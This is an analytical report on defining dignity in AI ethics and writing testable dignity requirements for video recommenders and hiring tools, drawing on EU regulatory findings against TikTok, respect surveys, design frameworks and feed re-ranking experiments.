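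Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) replied to Rueda and colleagues in the same journal eight months later, in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. They agree that people should stop using "dignity" loosely, but argue that it is not difficult to be precise, because researchers have already defined dignity for particular settings, such as workplaces and healthcare, and developed ways to measure it.

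They also argue that more concrete values can't replace dignity. In their view, autonomy, equality and fairness help to form dignity in the way that income, education and occupation help to form social class. A plumber may earn more than a librarian with a doctorate, so a researcher who knew only their incomes could easily misjudge their social class. Similarly, a hiring tool could respect one part of dignity and neglect another, for example by giving applicants full control over their data but addressing them with contempt.

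The analogy shows that no single value can replace dignity, but several together might. Researchers can combine income, education and occupation into an index of social class, but the index adds nothing to those three figures except the weights its makers chose. A separate measure of dignity would be worth having if it predicted something that measures of its parts did not, such as which applicants give up halfway through an application. Lamberton and colleagues recommend measuring both dignity and its parts, but they report no results comparing the two.

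Lamberton and colleagues' argument from complexity is less convincing. They start from Ashby's law of requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that regulating a complex system requires a correspondingly wide range of responses. They infer that AI calls for a concept as complex as dignity, whereas a stapler does not. But a team gains responses by having more distinct things it can check and change, and ten specific requirements give it more of these than one complex concept does.

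In practice, both sides would have a team state exactly what it means by dignity. The word can stay at the top of the hierarchy, where it prompts people to look for harms that a list of familiar values might miss, as long as no test depends on it. Stahl reports that the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity in discrimination cases because the notion was confusing and had become an additional burden on people claiming equality. A team would create the same burden if it asked applicants who had already shown unequal treatment to prove that their dignity had suffered as well.

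The dispute also affects how much weight dignity should have. In constitutional law, dignity often overrides everything else. In 2004, a German court held that police had violated a kidnapper's dignity by threatening him with violence, although they believed only he could lead them to a starving child. Stahl accepts that dignity takes absolute priority in cases of torture or slavery, but would otherwise treat it as "an equal among equals", to be weighed with values such as safety and privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven instead place dignity at the root of their hierarchy, with freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life serving it. A team could combine these positions by naming a few violations that no benefit can justify and weighing milder ones against other goals.

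### Respectful conduct and felt respect

Lamberton and colleagues ask writers on ethics to say whether they mean what designers do to convey respect or what users experience. A design meant to convey respect may not make users feel respected. In one of their examples, a firm has features that make customers in one market feel respected. When it copies those features into another market, people there see them as a sign that the firm cares more about its original customers.

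The Rotterdam interviews show how much people's sense of being respected depends on ordinary usability. Nineteen of the 20 participants used government digital services. Ten were satisfied with them, but 13 had at some point felt undignified while using them, so at least four had felt undignified and were still satisfied. Participants blamed confusing language, poor navigation, being unable to reach anyone for help and even maintenance downtime. One suspected that the language was complicated on purpose, to make people like them feel marginalised. Those who needed help from others described feeling stupid, ashamed or like a child. Yet when Abou Eddahab-Burke and Bauer asked participants whether the services took their dignity into account, only two said no, and five saw no connection between the services and dignity.

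Designers who aim only to make users feel respected may spend their time on irritations, such as an hour of maintenance downtime, that don't deny anyone's dignity. But if they look only at the service's conduct, they may not notice that a page they consider neutral makes a newcomer to the country feel stupid.

Felt respect cannot be the only standard for a hiring tool, because people can also feel respected when they aren't. An applicant might enjoy chatting with a friendly interview bot without knowing that the employer had filled the job the week before. And someone whom a sourcing tool passed over has no experience to report.

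It makes sense to write requirements about conduct and to check them by asking whether people feel respected. If a tool meets every requirement and rejected applicants still say that it humiliated them, the team has probably missed a norm. A failure to meet the requirements still counts as a failure even if those applicants are content.

### Surveys of felt respect

A team that wants such a check can start from a five-item survey. According to IDinsight's *Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions*, the survey concerns a specific, recent interaction and covers whether people

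- felt that the provider treated them with dignity
- felt that the provider listened to their requests
- felt respected
- felt valued
- felt supported.

The researchers tested it on 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China, who had dealt with medical professionals, financial service providers, or police or security forces. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how closely the answers to different items move together, was 0.9088 overall. It stayed above 0.7 in every country, setting and demographic subgroup.

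Alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* items with similar variances and an average correlation of *r*. With five items, an alpha of 0.91 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67, so someone who felt valued usually also felt supported and respected. The total score is therefore consistent, but the team can't tell from a low score which part of a process went wrong. They would need separate questions about, for example, the explanation or the waiting time.

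Using principal components analysis, a method for identifying common patterns in the answers, the researchers found that the items reflect a single construct. They reported a ρ of 0.4795. ρ often denotes the share of variation that the component explains, but an average correlation of 0.67 would imply a share of about 0.73. Anyone adopting the survey should check how the researchers calculated each figure, using their published data and analysis files.

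The researchers also compared the survey with existing scales for happiness, self-efficacy (belief in one's own abilities), self-dehumanisation and other traits. The correlations ranged from 0.1, which is very weak because the two scales share only 1% of their variation, to 0.8. The scores did not correlate with a scale for social desirability, which suggests that people were not just giving the answers they thought would look good.

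None of the three settings was a recommender or a hiring tool, so this study does not validate the survey for either. The item about listening to requests could be a particular problem in hiring because an applicant's main request is for the job, so rejected applicants may give low scores however well the employer treated them. Comparing scores from rejected applicants under two versions of the process would reduce this problem. With a recommender, it may be unclear which "interaction" the questions refer to, because people scroll through a feed without asking anyone for anything.

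Other scales suit this purpose no better. *Development and validation of the workplace dignity scale* (Lucas and Thomas, 2018) presents 18 items developed through focus groups, an expert panel and surveys of 401 and 542 people, but they concern employees rather than applicants. CRS's questionnaire has ten items about how an aid project treats its participants, and Pulte Institute's *Measuring respect for human dignity* reports field tests in India, Niger, the Philippines and Zambia. IDinsight (2025) concludes that no universally accepted tool measures every aspect of dignity, but considers the existing ones useful starting points. It also advises organisations that fear a trade-off between dignity and another goal to measure both. A hiring team worried that personal replies slow recruitment could record the delay as well as applicants' scores on a dignity scale.

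### The Dignity Lens and Dignity-Centered Design

Surveys take place after people have used the system, whereas the Dignity Lens is a tool for reviewing decisions during development. Lorenn Ruster and Thea Snow created the first version in 2021, building on the work of the dignity researcher Donna Hicks. The Centre for Public Impact's *Exploring the role of dignity in government AI Ethics instruments* describes dignity as the inherent value and vulnerability of individuals. It gives organisations a protective role of preventing and remedying violations, and a proactive role of promoting dignity, for instance by involving affected people in design. The proactive role partly fills a gap in Halbertal's list, which covers only violations.

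The best-documented user is SmartyGrants, an Australian grants platform whose CLASSIEfier software sorts grant records by subject, place and beneficiary. The team made a table of the decisions it took while building the software, matching each to Hicks's ten elements of dignity, a stage of development, and the protective or proactive role. An empty cell points to something nobody considered. For example, a hiring team might find that all its measures for rejected applicants deal with complaints and none help prevent the errors people complain about.

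In SmartyGrants' *The ethics of automated classification*, Ruster (2022) recounts that the exercise led the data director, Paola Oliva-Altamirano, to ask "the dignity of whom?", since users, data owners, developers and the people described in the data may have different interests. Ruster adds that it drew attention to elements of dignity the team had not considered and gave it ideas for improvement. But the paper shows that the team applied the Lens after making its decisions, so this first use could not have influenced them.

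Ruster, Oliva-Altamirano and Daniell (2025) report in *The Dignity Lens* that they developed the framework in three organisations, the most recent of which has begun to embed it in everyday work. Schulz (2026) reports in *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human* that the SmartyGrants team now documents the purpose, intended users, possible failures and human effects of its AI tools at every stage, and that staff may delay a release if necessary. Oliva-Altamirano says these reviews usually lead to clearer communication and more inclusive design.

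This is good evidence that a team can keep using the Lens for years, which is more than many ethics tools achieve, but weak evidence that the Lens changed a product. Schulz, writing on the company's own site, names no feature that a review changed and does not compare users' experiences before and after. Lamberton and colleagues cite the team's continued use as a sign that the framework is meaningful, but Ruster is one of those colleagues. They also cite a dignity-based reflection practice for start-ups, which Ruster (2023), in *Dignity-centred reflective practice for responsible action in technology startups*, describes as an "in-progress" prototype.

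Dignity-Centered Design is a newer framework. In *Designing for dignity*, Perri Moore (2026) draws on healthcare traditions and an existing Dignity Index to set out its three dimensions (individual, relational and systemic), five principles and a "Dignity Spectrum" for assessing design choices. A team considering automatic rejection could ask what the applicant will experience, how the change will shift power between applicant and recruiter, and what will happen if every large employer does the same. The team would then place automatic rejection on the spectrum and compare it with alternatives. Moore applies the framework to healthcare AI as an aid to reflection, which may well be useful but does not show that any product treated people better as a result.

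Both frameworks take little effort to try. A team can collect the missing evidence itself by recording what it planned before each review, what it changed afterwards and whether the change improved results in a later test.

### What the team should write down

A team using either framework still has to choose a definition of dignity. The table lists the choices the team should record before it writes norms, with made-up example entries for a hiring tool.

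| Choice | Entry for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| What dignity means | A worth that all people have equally and cannot earn or lose |
| What counts as a violation | Leaving people helpless or taking away control over how the tool represents them; using them merely as means; discarding what they offer without considering it |
| Whose dignity | Applicants and people in searched databases; recruiters, whose interests the team records separately |
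| Conduct or experience | Requirements cover conduct; a survey of felt respect checks for gaps |
| Relation to other values | Privacy and equal treatment have their own requirements, and good survey scores cannot make up for failing them |
| Priority | No benefit justifies deceiving applicants about whether a job exists; the team weighs lesser violations against cost and speed, and records its reasons |
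| When to reconsider | Rejected applicants repeatedly describe a humiliation that no requirement covers |

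## Writing dignity requirements for a recommender

Once a team has defined dignity and listed what counts as a violation, it can check its own system for violations. In a recommender it may find none, because a single recommendation rarely seems to violate anyone's dignity.

### Harm in the pattern

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can do harm when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat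 in a day" clips. Officials said one such clip might do no harm but a long run of them could, especially to young or vulnerable viewers. TikTok can still challenge the findings. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises two earlier studies in which Amnesty International documented a similar pattern.

The Commission treats this as a risk to mental health. It is also a dignity problem if the feed uses a person's low mood to keep them watching. A reviewer who checked each video separately would pass all of them.

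Three parties have a claim on what a recommender shows. Suppose a video shows a drunk man falling off a bicycle outside his front door. The viewer is anyone the app recommends it to. The person depicted is the man, who may have no account and may not know the video exists. The maker is whoever filmed and posted it.

Each party can suffer from a different pattern. For a viewer, the pattern builds up over time, as one video on a theme follows another. For the man, it builds up across viewers, since two million strangers laughing at him is much worse than one. For a maker, it is all the times the app passed over their work. A tester can look for all three in the same log of recommendations by grouping it by viewer, by person depicted or by maker. Grouping by person depicted is harder because the app would have to recognise faces, which creates a privacy problem, so a team will usually have to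 start from complaints instead.

### Norms and requirements for each party

The table applies Halbertal's three violations, as Aizenberg and van den Hoven list them, to the three parties. The entries are made-up examples for a video app, and a real team would have to justify every number.

| Party | Violation | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Humiliation | People control how the app represents them | A profile page shows every interest the app has inferred. Once a person deletes one, it stops affecting recommendations within 24 hours, on all of 300 test accounts |
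| Viewer | Instrumentalisation | The app does not hold people's attention with material that harms them through repetition | On a published list of themes, such as self-harm and extreme dieting, no test account gets more than 3 videos in any 50 in a row or 20 in a day |
| Viewer | Rejection of one's gift | The app acts on what people say they want | After a test account marks a theme "not interested", at most 1 in 500 recommendations comes from that theme, both on the next day and 60 days later |
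| Person depicted | Humiliation | The app does not spread videos that degrade an identifiable person without their agreement | When the person reports such a video, the app stops recommending it within two hours, and a reviewer decides within a day |
| Person depicted | Instrumentalisation | The app does not use a private person's distress to attract an audience | Unless the person consents, the app recommends no video that reviewers have labelled as showing a private person's injury, grief or breakdown to people who do not follow the maker |
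| Person depicted | Rejection of one's gift | **None** | **None** |
| Maker | Humiliation | Makers can find out that the app has restricted their work, and can answer | Within 24 hours the maker gets a notice naming the video and the rule. A person who can lift the restriction answers any appeal within three days |
| Maker | Instrumentalisation | **None** | **None** |
| Maker | Rejection of one's gift | The app gives new work a chance before judging it | Every new video that breaks no rule reaches at least 100 people outside the maker's followers within seven days |

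Two cells remain empty. One is for the man on the bicycle, who offered nothing to the app, so the app has no gift of his to reject. (Someone who performs in a video is partly its maker and has a maker's claims.) The other is instrumentalisation of the maker. Instrumentalisation includes treating people as exchangeable, and every ranking treats videos as substitutes for one another, so a requirement to stop would abolish the recommender. Makers may well have a claim to a share of the income from their work, but that belongs in a contract, and reordering the feed would not satisfy it.

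Some of the requirements take up a large share of an app's recommendations. If makers post 20,000 new videos a day, showing each to 100 people takes two million recommendations, a fifth of the total for an app that makes ten million a day. Other requirements can hurt people they were meant to help. If the list of themes included grief, the limit of 3 in 50 would hinder a widow looking for others in mourning, so the team might let adults lift the limit on that theme by asking.

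Instrumentalisation can also occur in testing. Citing a Bloomberg report, Martin describes an internal TikTok review concerning a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. His feed had repeatedly shown him material about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Banning control groups would stop a company from learning whether its safeguards work. A team could instead require that such a test exclude minors, end after a fixed number of weeks, and stop early if the safeguard proves effective.

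### Bans, filters and appeals

A ban rules out a whole kind of recommendation, on the assumption that people can describe it in advance and that no case of it is worth allowing. Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, give the example of software that suggests ending an elderly person's care because it predicts a short life. A ban on such suggestions is specific enough to enforce. They also say that recommendations affecting other people's livelihood are generally incompatible with human dignity. Taken literally, this would forbid ranking musicians, restaurants and job applicants, so it would need much narrower wording before anyone could adopt it. Bans also fail when a system achieves the forbidden result in a way the wording does not cover.

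In 2019 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, named dignity as one of the values behind its Community Standards, the rules on what people may post. It wrote that it expects people to respect the dignity of others and not to harass or degrade them. More specific rules, such as those on bullying, determine what is banned. As Meta worded it, the value places a duty on people who post. It doesn't cover a feed that shows a permitted video to two million people because they find its subject ridiculous.

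A filter estimates whether each item breaks a rule and withholds those that probably do. Often, though, the violation isn't visible in the item itself. The video of the fall, for example, is humiliating if a neighbour posted it but may be a good joke if the man posted it himself. Filters also produce many false alarms when violations are rare.

An appeal procedure depends on people knowing that a decision exists and having the energy to contest it. Under the DSA, all but the smallest platforms must give users reasons when they remove or demote a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules, and must not leave complaints to software alone. This helps people who post videos, but a viewer caught in a run of sad ones has no decision to appeal, because the platform never made one about the run as a whole. The man on the bicycle can report the video, but the platform may leave it up if it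 is legal and within the rules.

### What a filter means for makers

Suppose an app makes 10 million recommendations a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, humiliate an identifiable person. The team adds a filter that catches 90% of the humiliating recommendations (its recall) but also withholds 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Humiliating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
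| Withheld | 9,000 | 49,950 | 58,950 |
| Shown | 1,000 | 9,940,050 | 9,941,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,950 withheld recommendations, about 15%, are humiliating. Harmless recommendations outnumber humiliating ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them causes many to be withheld. If the filter has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and a share *p* of all recommendations are humiliating, then the humiliating share of withheld recommendations is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To raise that share to half without losing recall, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.09%.

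The filter may still be worth using. It withholds about five and a half harmless recommendations for every humiliating one it stops, and many people would accept that tradeoff because losing a recommendation usually does little harm and public humiliation can do a great deal. But the losses fall on a few makers. If the app recommends each video 100 times a day and the filter treats all 100 alike, it stops about 590 videos out of 100,000, of which 90 are humiliating and 500 are harmless. The makers of those 500 videos each lose the whole day's audience. They are also unlikely to be a random selection, because a video in which someone describes being bullied contains many of the same words as a video that bullies someone.

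Suppose that a fifth of the wrongly blocked makers appeal, along with one in twenty of the others. That makes about 104 appeals, and reviewers who never erred would grant 96% of them. The other 400 wrongly blocked makers would stay blocked. A manager who knew only that fewer than one in five blocked makers had appealed might think the filter was working well. If the app sent no notices, there would be no appeals. The team should have someone review a random sample of everything the filter withholds, whether or not anyone has complained.

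It could also have people check all 590 videos before the filter's decision becomes final. At five minutes each, this takes 49 hours of work a day. If the reviewers are right 95% of the time, about 25 harmless videos and 85 humiliating ones stay blocked, so about 77% of the blocked videos are now humiliating, but four or five humiliating videos go back into the feed. The team must also decide whether to keep recommending a video while it awaits review, which puts the person depicted at risk, or to pause it, which disadvantages the maker.

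The 1,000 missed recommendations are harder to study because they are so rare. A random sample of 10,000 recommendations shown to users would contain about one, which is far too few to confirm that recall is 90%. Reports from the people depicted can reveal some of the misses that sampling doesn't find, which is another reason to let people report without an account.

### Limits on the list and terms in the objective

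To deal with patterns, a requirement has to apply to the whole feed. A ranking constraint does this by limiting what a list may contain, as in the rule of 3 videos in 50. To set one, the team has to be able to recognise the theme and know roughly how much repetition does harm. With only a per-list limit, someone who watches 1,000 videos a day could still see 60 on the theme, so the table adds a daily limit.

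TikTok already has a safeguard of this kind. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, which describes "dispersion" models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Compared with the template for a CV database, the report describes a behaviour but gives no threshold for how much repetition the models allow. It also uses the wrong measure. As evidence that the remaining risk is only medium, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules, but dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. As Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

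A team can also add a term to the objective, the formula that the recommender tries to maximise. A simple version gives each item the score *e* − *λd*, where *e* is predicted engagement, *d* is predicted disrespect and *λ* is the weight the team chooses. This suits mild harms, because a slightly rude but very informative video can still do well. However, enough engagement can make up for any amount of disrespect. If *λ* is 0.2, a humiliating video with *e* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.8 scores 0.14, which beats a harmless one with *e* = 0.12. If a team has decided that no benefit justifies a violation, it has to use a ban or a constraint instead.

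### What engagement ranking amplifies

People may keep using a feed that treats them badly, so continued use is not a substitute for dignity requirements. The best evidence for this comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

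Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary). They were also more hostile towards the other political side by 0.24, and reading them made users feel worse about that side by 0.17. The comparison feed came from accounts the same users followed, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Time spent therefore doesn't show that people value what they see, let alone that the feed respects the people the tweets attack.

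Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether different ranking would change anything in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and support for political violence, and marked posts that expressed at least four. One experiment moved the marked posts down, and another added more of them.

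On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, though this effect had gone by the final survey. Re-posts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

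The largest test so far had more mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months. Some rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, while others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

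Stray and colleagues found that promoting constructive posts alone did not significantly reduce polarization. A version that also demoted insults and outrage did, and it did not significantly worsen people's experiences. However, they could not statistically distinguish the two versions. Adding news reduced polarization by about as much as the second version but made experiences worse.

These effects are small, and earlier experiments that restored chronological order or reduced re-shared posts on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The results make it hard for a platform to argue that ranking by something other than engagement would ruin its business. They are much weaker evidence about dignity, because neither experiment measured whether the feed had humiliated anyone.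 A person can dislike the other party a little less and still be the subject of a cruel video. A team that wants to use re-ranking for dignity would have to repeat such an experiment with its own measures, such as the number of confirmed reports from people depicted.

Adding objectives to a recommender also requires care with published research. *Project HERMES*, a project account from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes a case study of five publications on multi-objective recommenders. Errors in shared code had spread from one publication to the next, so the agreement between their results was not independent evidence. A team that borrows such a method would be safer building its own evaluation.

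### Leaving the choice to users

Another option is to let people decide what their feeds should promote. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension that re-ranks X according to any combination of 78 values the user selects. From studies with 12 and 257 people, they concluded that users' needs are diverse enough to require a large library of values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar system and a test of whether people can distinguish a feed ranked by a chosen value from their usual one. This is a sensible check because a control should make a difference that users can notice.

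User control depends on people finding the settings, knowing what they want and continuing to adjust the settings, and on the settings working. According to the Commission, TikTok's settings do not work well enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. Isola notes that TikTok measures such tools by how many people use them, when it should measure whether those people then see fewer harmful sequences. The table therefore requires the test to be repeated after 60 days.

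Even a perfect control would protect only the viewer. People who enjoy videos of strangers falling over could set their feeds to show nothing else, and the strangers would have no say. Milli and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they simulated a feed of the tweets that users said they valued most. That feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but it may also have reinforced the views people already held.

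### EU rules on manipulation and choice

EU law already imposes some requirements of each kind. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A feed that is merely hard to stop scrolling probably won't meet all these conditions. The DSA also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

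The DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria that determine what the recommender shows, and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. An auditor can easily verify that the explanation and the version without profiling exist, but they may not help anyone, since a platform can comply even if few people read the explanation and nobody enjoys the alternative feed.

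The broadest duty falls on the largest platforms, which must assess the risks their recommenders create for society and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission relied on this duty in the November case against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission had already issued preliminary findings in February about infinite scroll, which can put people in an "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

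People who write requirements can learn from the Commission's method as well as its conclusions. Its investigators examined about 20,000 videos with specialists in mental health and system design. They had internal documents, but an official told reporters that they had not needed the exact algorithm. A team's own auditors could likewise test the feed from outside, using accounts that behave like users, and reuse the test after engineers replace the model. The Commission keeps its specific tests secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. A company could do the same by publishing the threshold but hiding the test accounts from the ranking team.

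Two proposed EU laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, go further. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also let the Commission add to a list of forbidden patterns, which makes the ban easier to update than most. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users.

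The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would restrict the recommender's inputs. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms to rely *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children, whereas Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes it as making recommenders drop implicit engagement signals for minors. The difference matters to engineers because, under a "solely" rule, a platform could comply by adding one question about favourite topics, weighting the answer at 1% and changing nothing else. A tester would need a minimum weight or, better, a limit on the harmful sequences that children actually receive. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, platforms have the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026)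 explains that these include adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content.

### Two attempts to start from values

Digital Humanism, a movement that began in 2019, holds that people's dignity, freedom and self-determination should be the measure of digital technology. Besides the bans mentioned above, Prem and colleagues propose that recommenders tell users what they optimise for, and that people keep their preference profiles outside the platform and move them between services. The first is close to testable, because if a platform published its five most heavily weighted signals, an auditor could compare that list with the running system's settings. The second would give people control over how a recommender represents them, which is one of the things people lose in humiliation as Halbertal describes it. But Prem and colleagues present both as directions for research and report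 no system that follows them. They also acknowledge that putting the movement's principles into practice will take significant effort.

Project HERMES concentrates on whom to consult. The researchers sorted everyone the recommender might affect by how strongly it affects their values and how much influence they have over its design. They then gave priority in the workshops to groups that are highly affected but underrepresented. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale, which produced a top-ten list for each group, and then discussed scenarios and possible solutions. Finally, the researchers linked the values to norms, design requirements and technical solutions.

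Business stakeholders emphasised organisational goals and efficiency, while people outside the company emphasised user well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could implement, such as transparency and accuracy. A team whose developers write the requirements alone may therefore overlook dignity, which is unlikely to be among the values they find easiest to implement. KInIT's account doesn't mention dignity. It gives no number of participants and no example of a finished requirement, so it supports the method for selecting participants better than the results.

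Top-ten lists also put dignity at risk because they can leave out a value that matters enormously to a few people but that most participants never need. Most users will never be the subject of a humiliating video, and the man on the bicycle may not be a user. A team could find people like him among those who have asked it to take a video down, interview them separately, and keep their requirements even if nobody else ranks them highly.

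## Writing dignity requirements for a hiring tool

Job applicants usually know that they have applied and can say how they want an employer to treat them, whereas the person in a humiliating video may never learn that an app recommended it. Three of the nine job seekers Kaya and Bogers interviewed wanted feedback from the company, which one called "a decent reject". Another wanted advertisements clear enough to keep people from applying for unsuitable jobs, and several wanted employers to judge them only on their qualifications.

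*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, summarises research finding that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it relates to the job, lets them show what they can do, is consistent, comes with an explanation and treats them respectfully.

Wasted time is the easiest complaint to measure, though it isn't on that list. Suppose 20,000 people apply for jobs that require a forklift licence, and the tool gives everyone a 30-minute test before it checks for the licence. If 12,000 applicants have no licence, they spend 6,000 hours on a test that could not have helped them. The employer doesn't pay for those hours, so it may never notice them. Checking for the licence first would avoid this waste at almost no cost to the employer.

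### From requests to requirements

The other requests take more work. The requirements below are made-up examples, and the last column describes how a tool could meet each one and still treat people badly.

| Subject | Requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before people start an application, a page lists each step at which software scores or rejects them, and how long the step takes. After reading it, 45 of 50 test applicants can say whether software alone may reject them | People who need the job have to accept whatever the page describes |
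| Explanation | Every rejection names the criterion the person did not meet. When a tester adds the missing evidence to copies of 100 rejected applications, the tool passes at least 95 | The criterion has little to do with the job |
| Contestation | Rejected applicants have 14 days to correct a fact or dispute a judgement, and the employer does not fill the vacancy until it has answered them | Everyone gets the same answer |
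| Human review | A person who can reverse the decision reads the application before seeing the tool's score, and finds at least 36 of the 40 wrong rejections that an auditor plants each quarter | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Disability | Any applicant can choose another format for a timed, spoken or recorded step without naming a diagnosis, and gets it within three working days | Recruiters see the request and treat it as a bad sign |
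| Inference | The tool scores only the criteria in the advertisement. When actors re-record 50 interviews word for word, no score changes by more than 2 points out of 100 | The tool infers personality from the words instead |

Tests of the tool's explanations should check that the stated reason affected the result, as well as that the message arrived and matches the log. If the tool tells an applicant that they lack experience with night shifts, adding that experience should change the result. A tool that ranks people needs a different message, because an applicant can meet every criterion and still come 41st when the employer interviews 40. An honest message would include this fact and the criterion on which the others did better.

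When someone contests a decision, Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the burden of proof to fall first on whoever operates the algorithm. In hiring, the employer would have to show that the criterion matters and that the tool read the application correctly before the applicant has to prove anything. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also want the people who would contest decisions to help decide what counts as an understandable justification. A team could show draft rejection messages to people who have recently been turned down and ask them what they would dispute.

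A deaf applicant can't take a telephone interview, and someone who stammers may lose marks because the speech recognition garbled an answer. Discrimination law already requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. The requirement in the table goes a little further by letting people ask for another format without first describing their condition to a stranger.

### Inferring personality and emotion

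On Halbertal's account, people can be humiliated by losing control over how others represent them. Applicants normally have some of this control because they decide which jobs to list, how to explain a gap and which achievements to put first. A tool that scores "conscientiousness" from the pauses in someone's speech adds a claim about the applicant that the applicant never made.

Such a claim is also unusually hard to rebut. If the tool overlooks a welding certificate, the applicant can send it again, but no document can prove that someone is conscientious in the model's sense, which may mean only that they resemble recordings of past employees. Emotion inference goes further. People are ordinarily the first authority on what they feel, so a tool that records "lacks enthusiasm" contradicts them about their own feelings and gives them no chance to reply. Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that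 statistical systems score people by comparing their data with other people's, whatever the circumstances behind the data. An applicant who speaks flatly after a night at a parent's hospital bed could get the same score as someone who doesn't want the job.

Applicants may also change how they present themselves to suit the software. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people emphasise their analytical characteristics when they believe AI is assessing them, which could alter who gets hired and make the assessment less valid. An applicant whose strength is calming angry customers might hide it.

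Recruiters also infer personality, often from a handshake, but they keep no record that anyone could check, whereas an auditor can at least look for patterns in stored scores. However, a recruiter who thinks an applicant seems hesitant can ask about it, and the applicant can explain. One vendor's model may also repeat the same mistake about the same person at hundreds of employers, while a bad impression on one recruiter usually loses the applicant only one job.

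Employers have a legitimate interest in how people will behave at work. If a job requires patience, the tool could tell applicants what it will score, then give them a simulated call with a difficult customer. A reviewer can listen to the recording and hear whether the applicant was patient. A score based on that call seems much easier to defend than one derived from the applicant's face.

### What EU law forbids and demands

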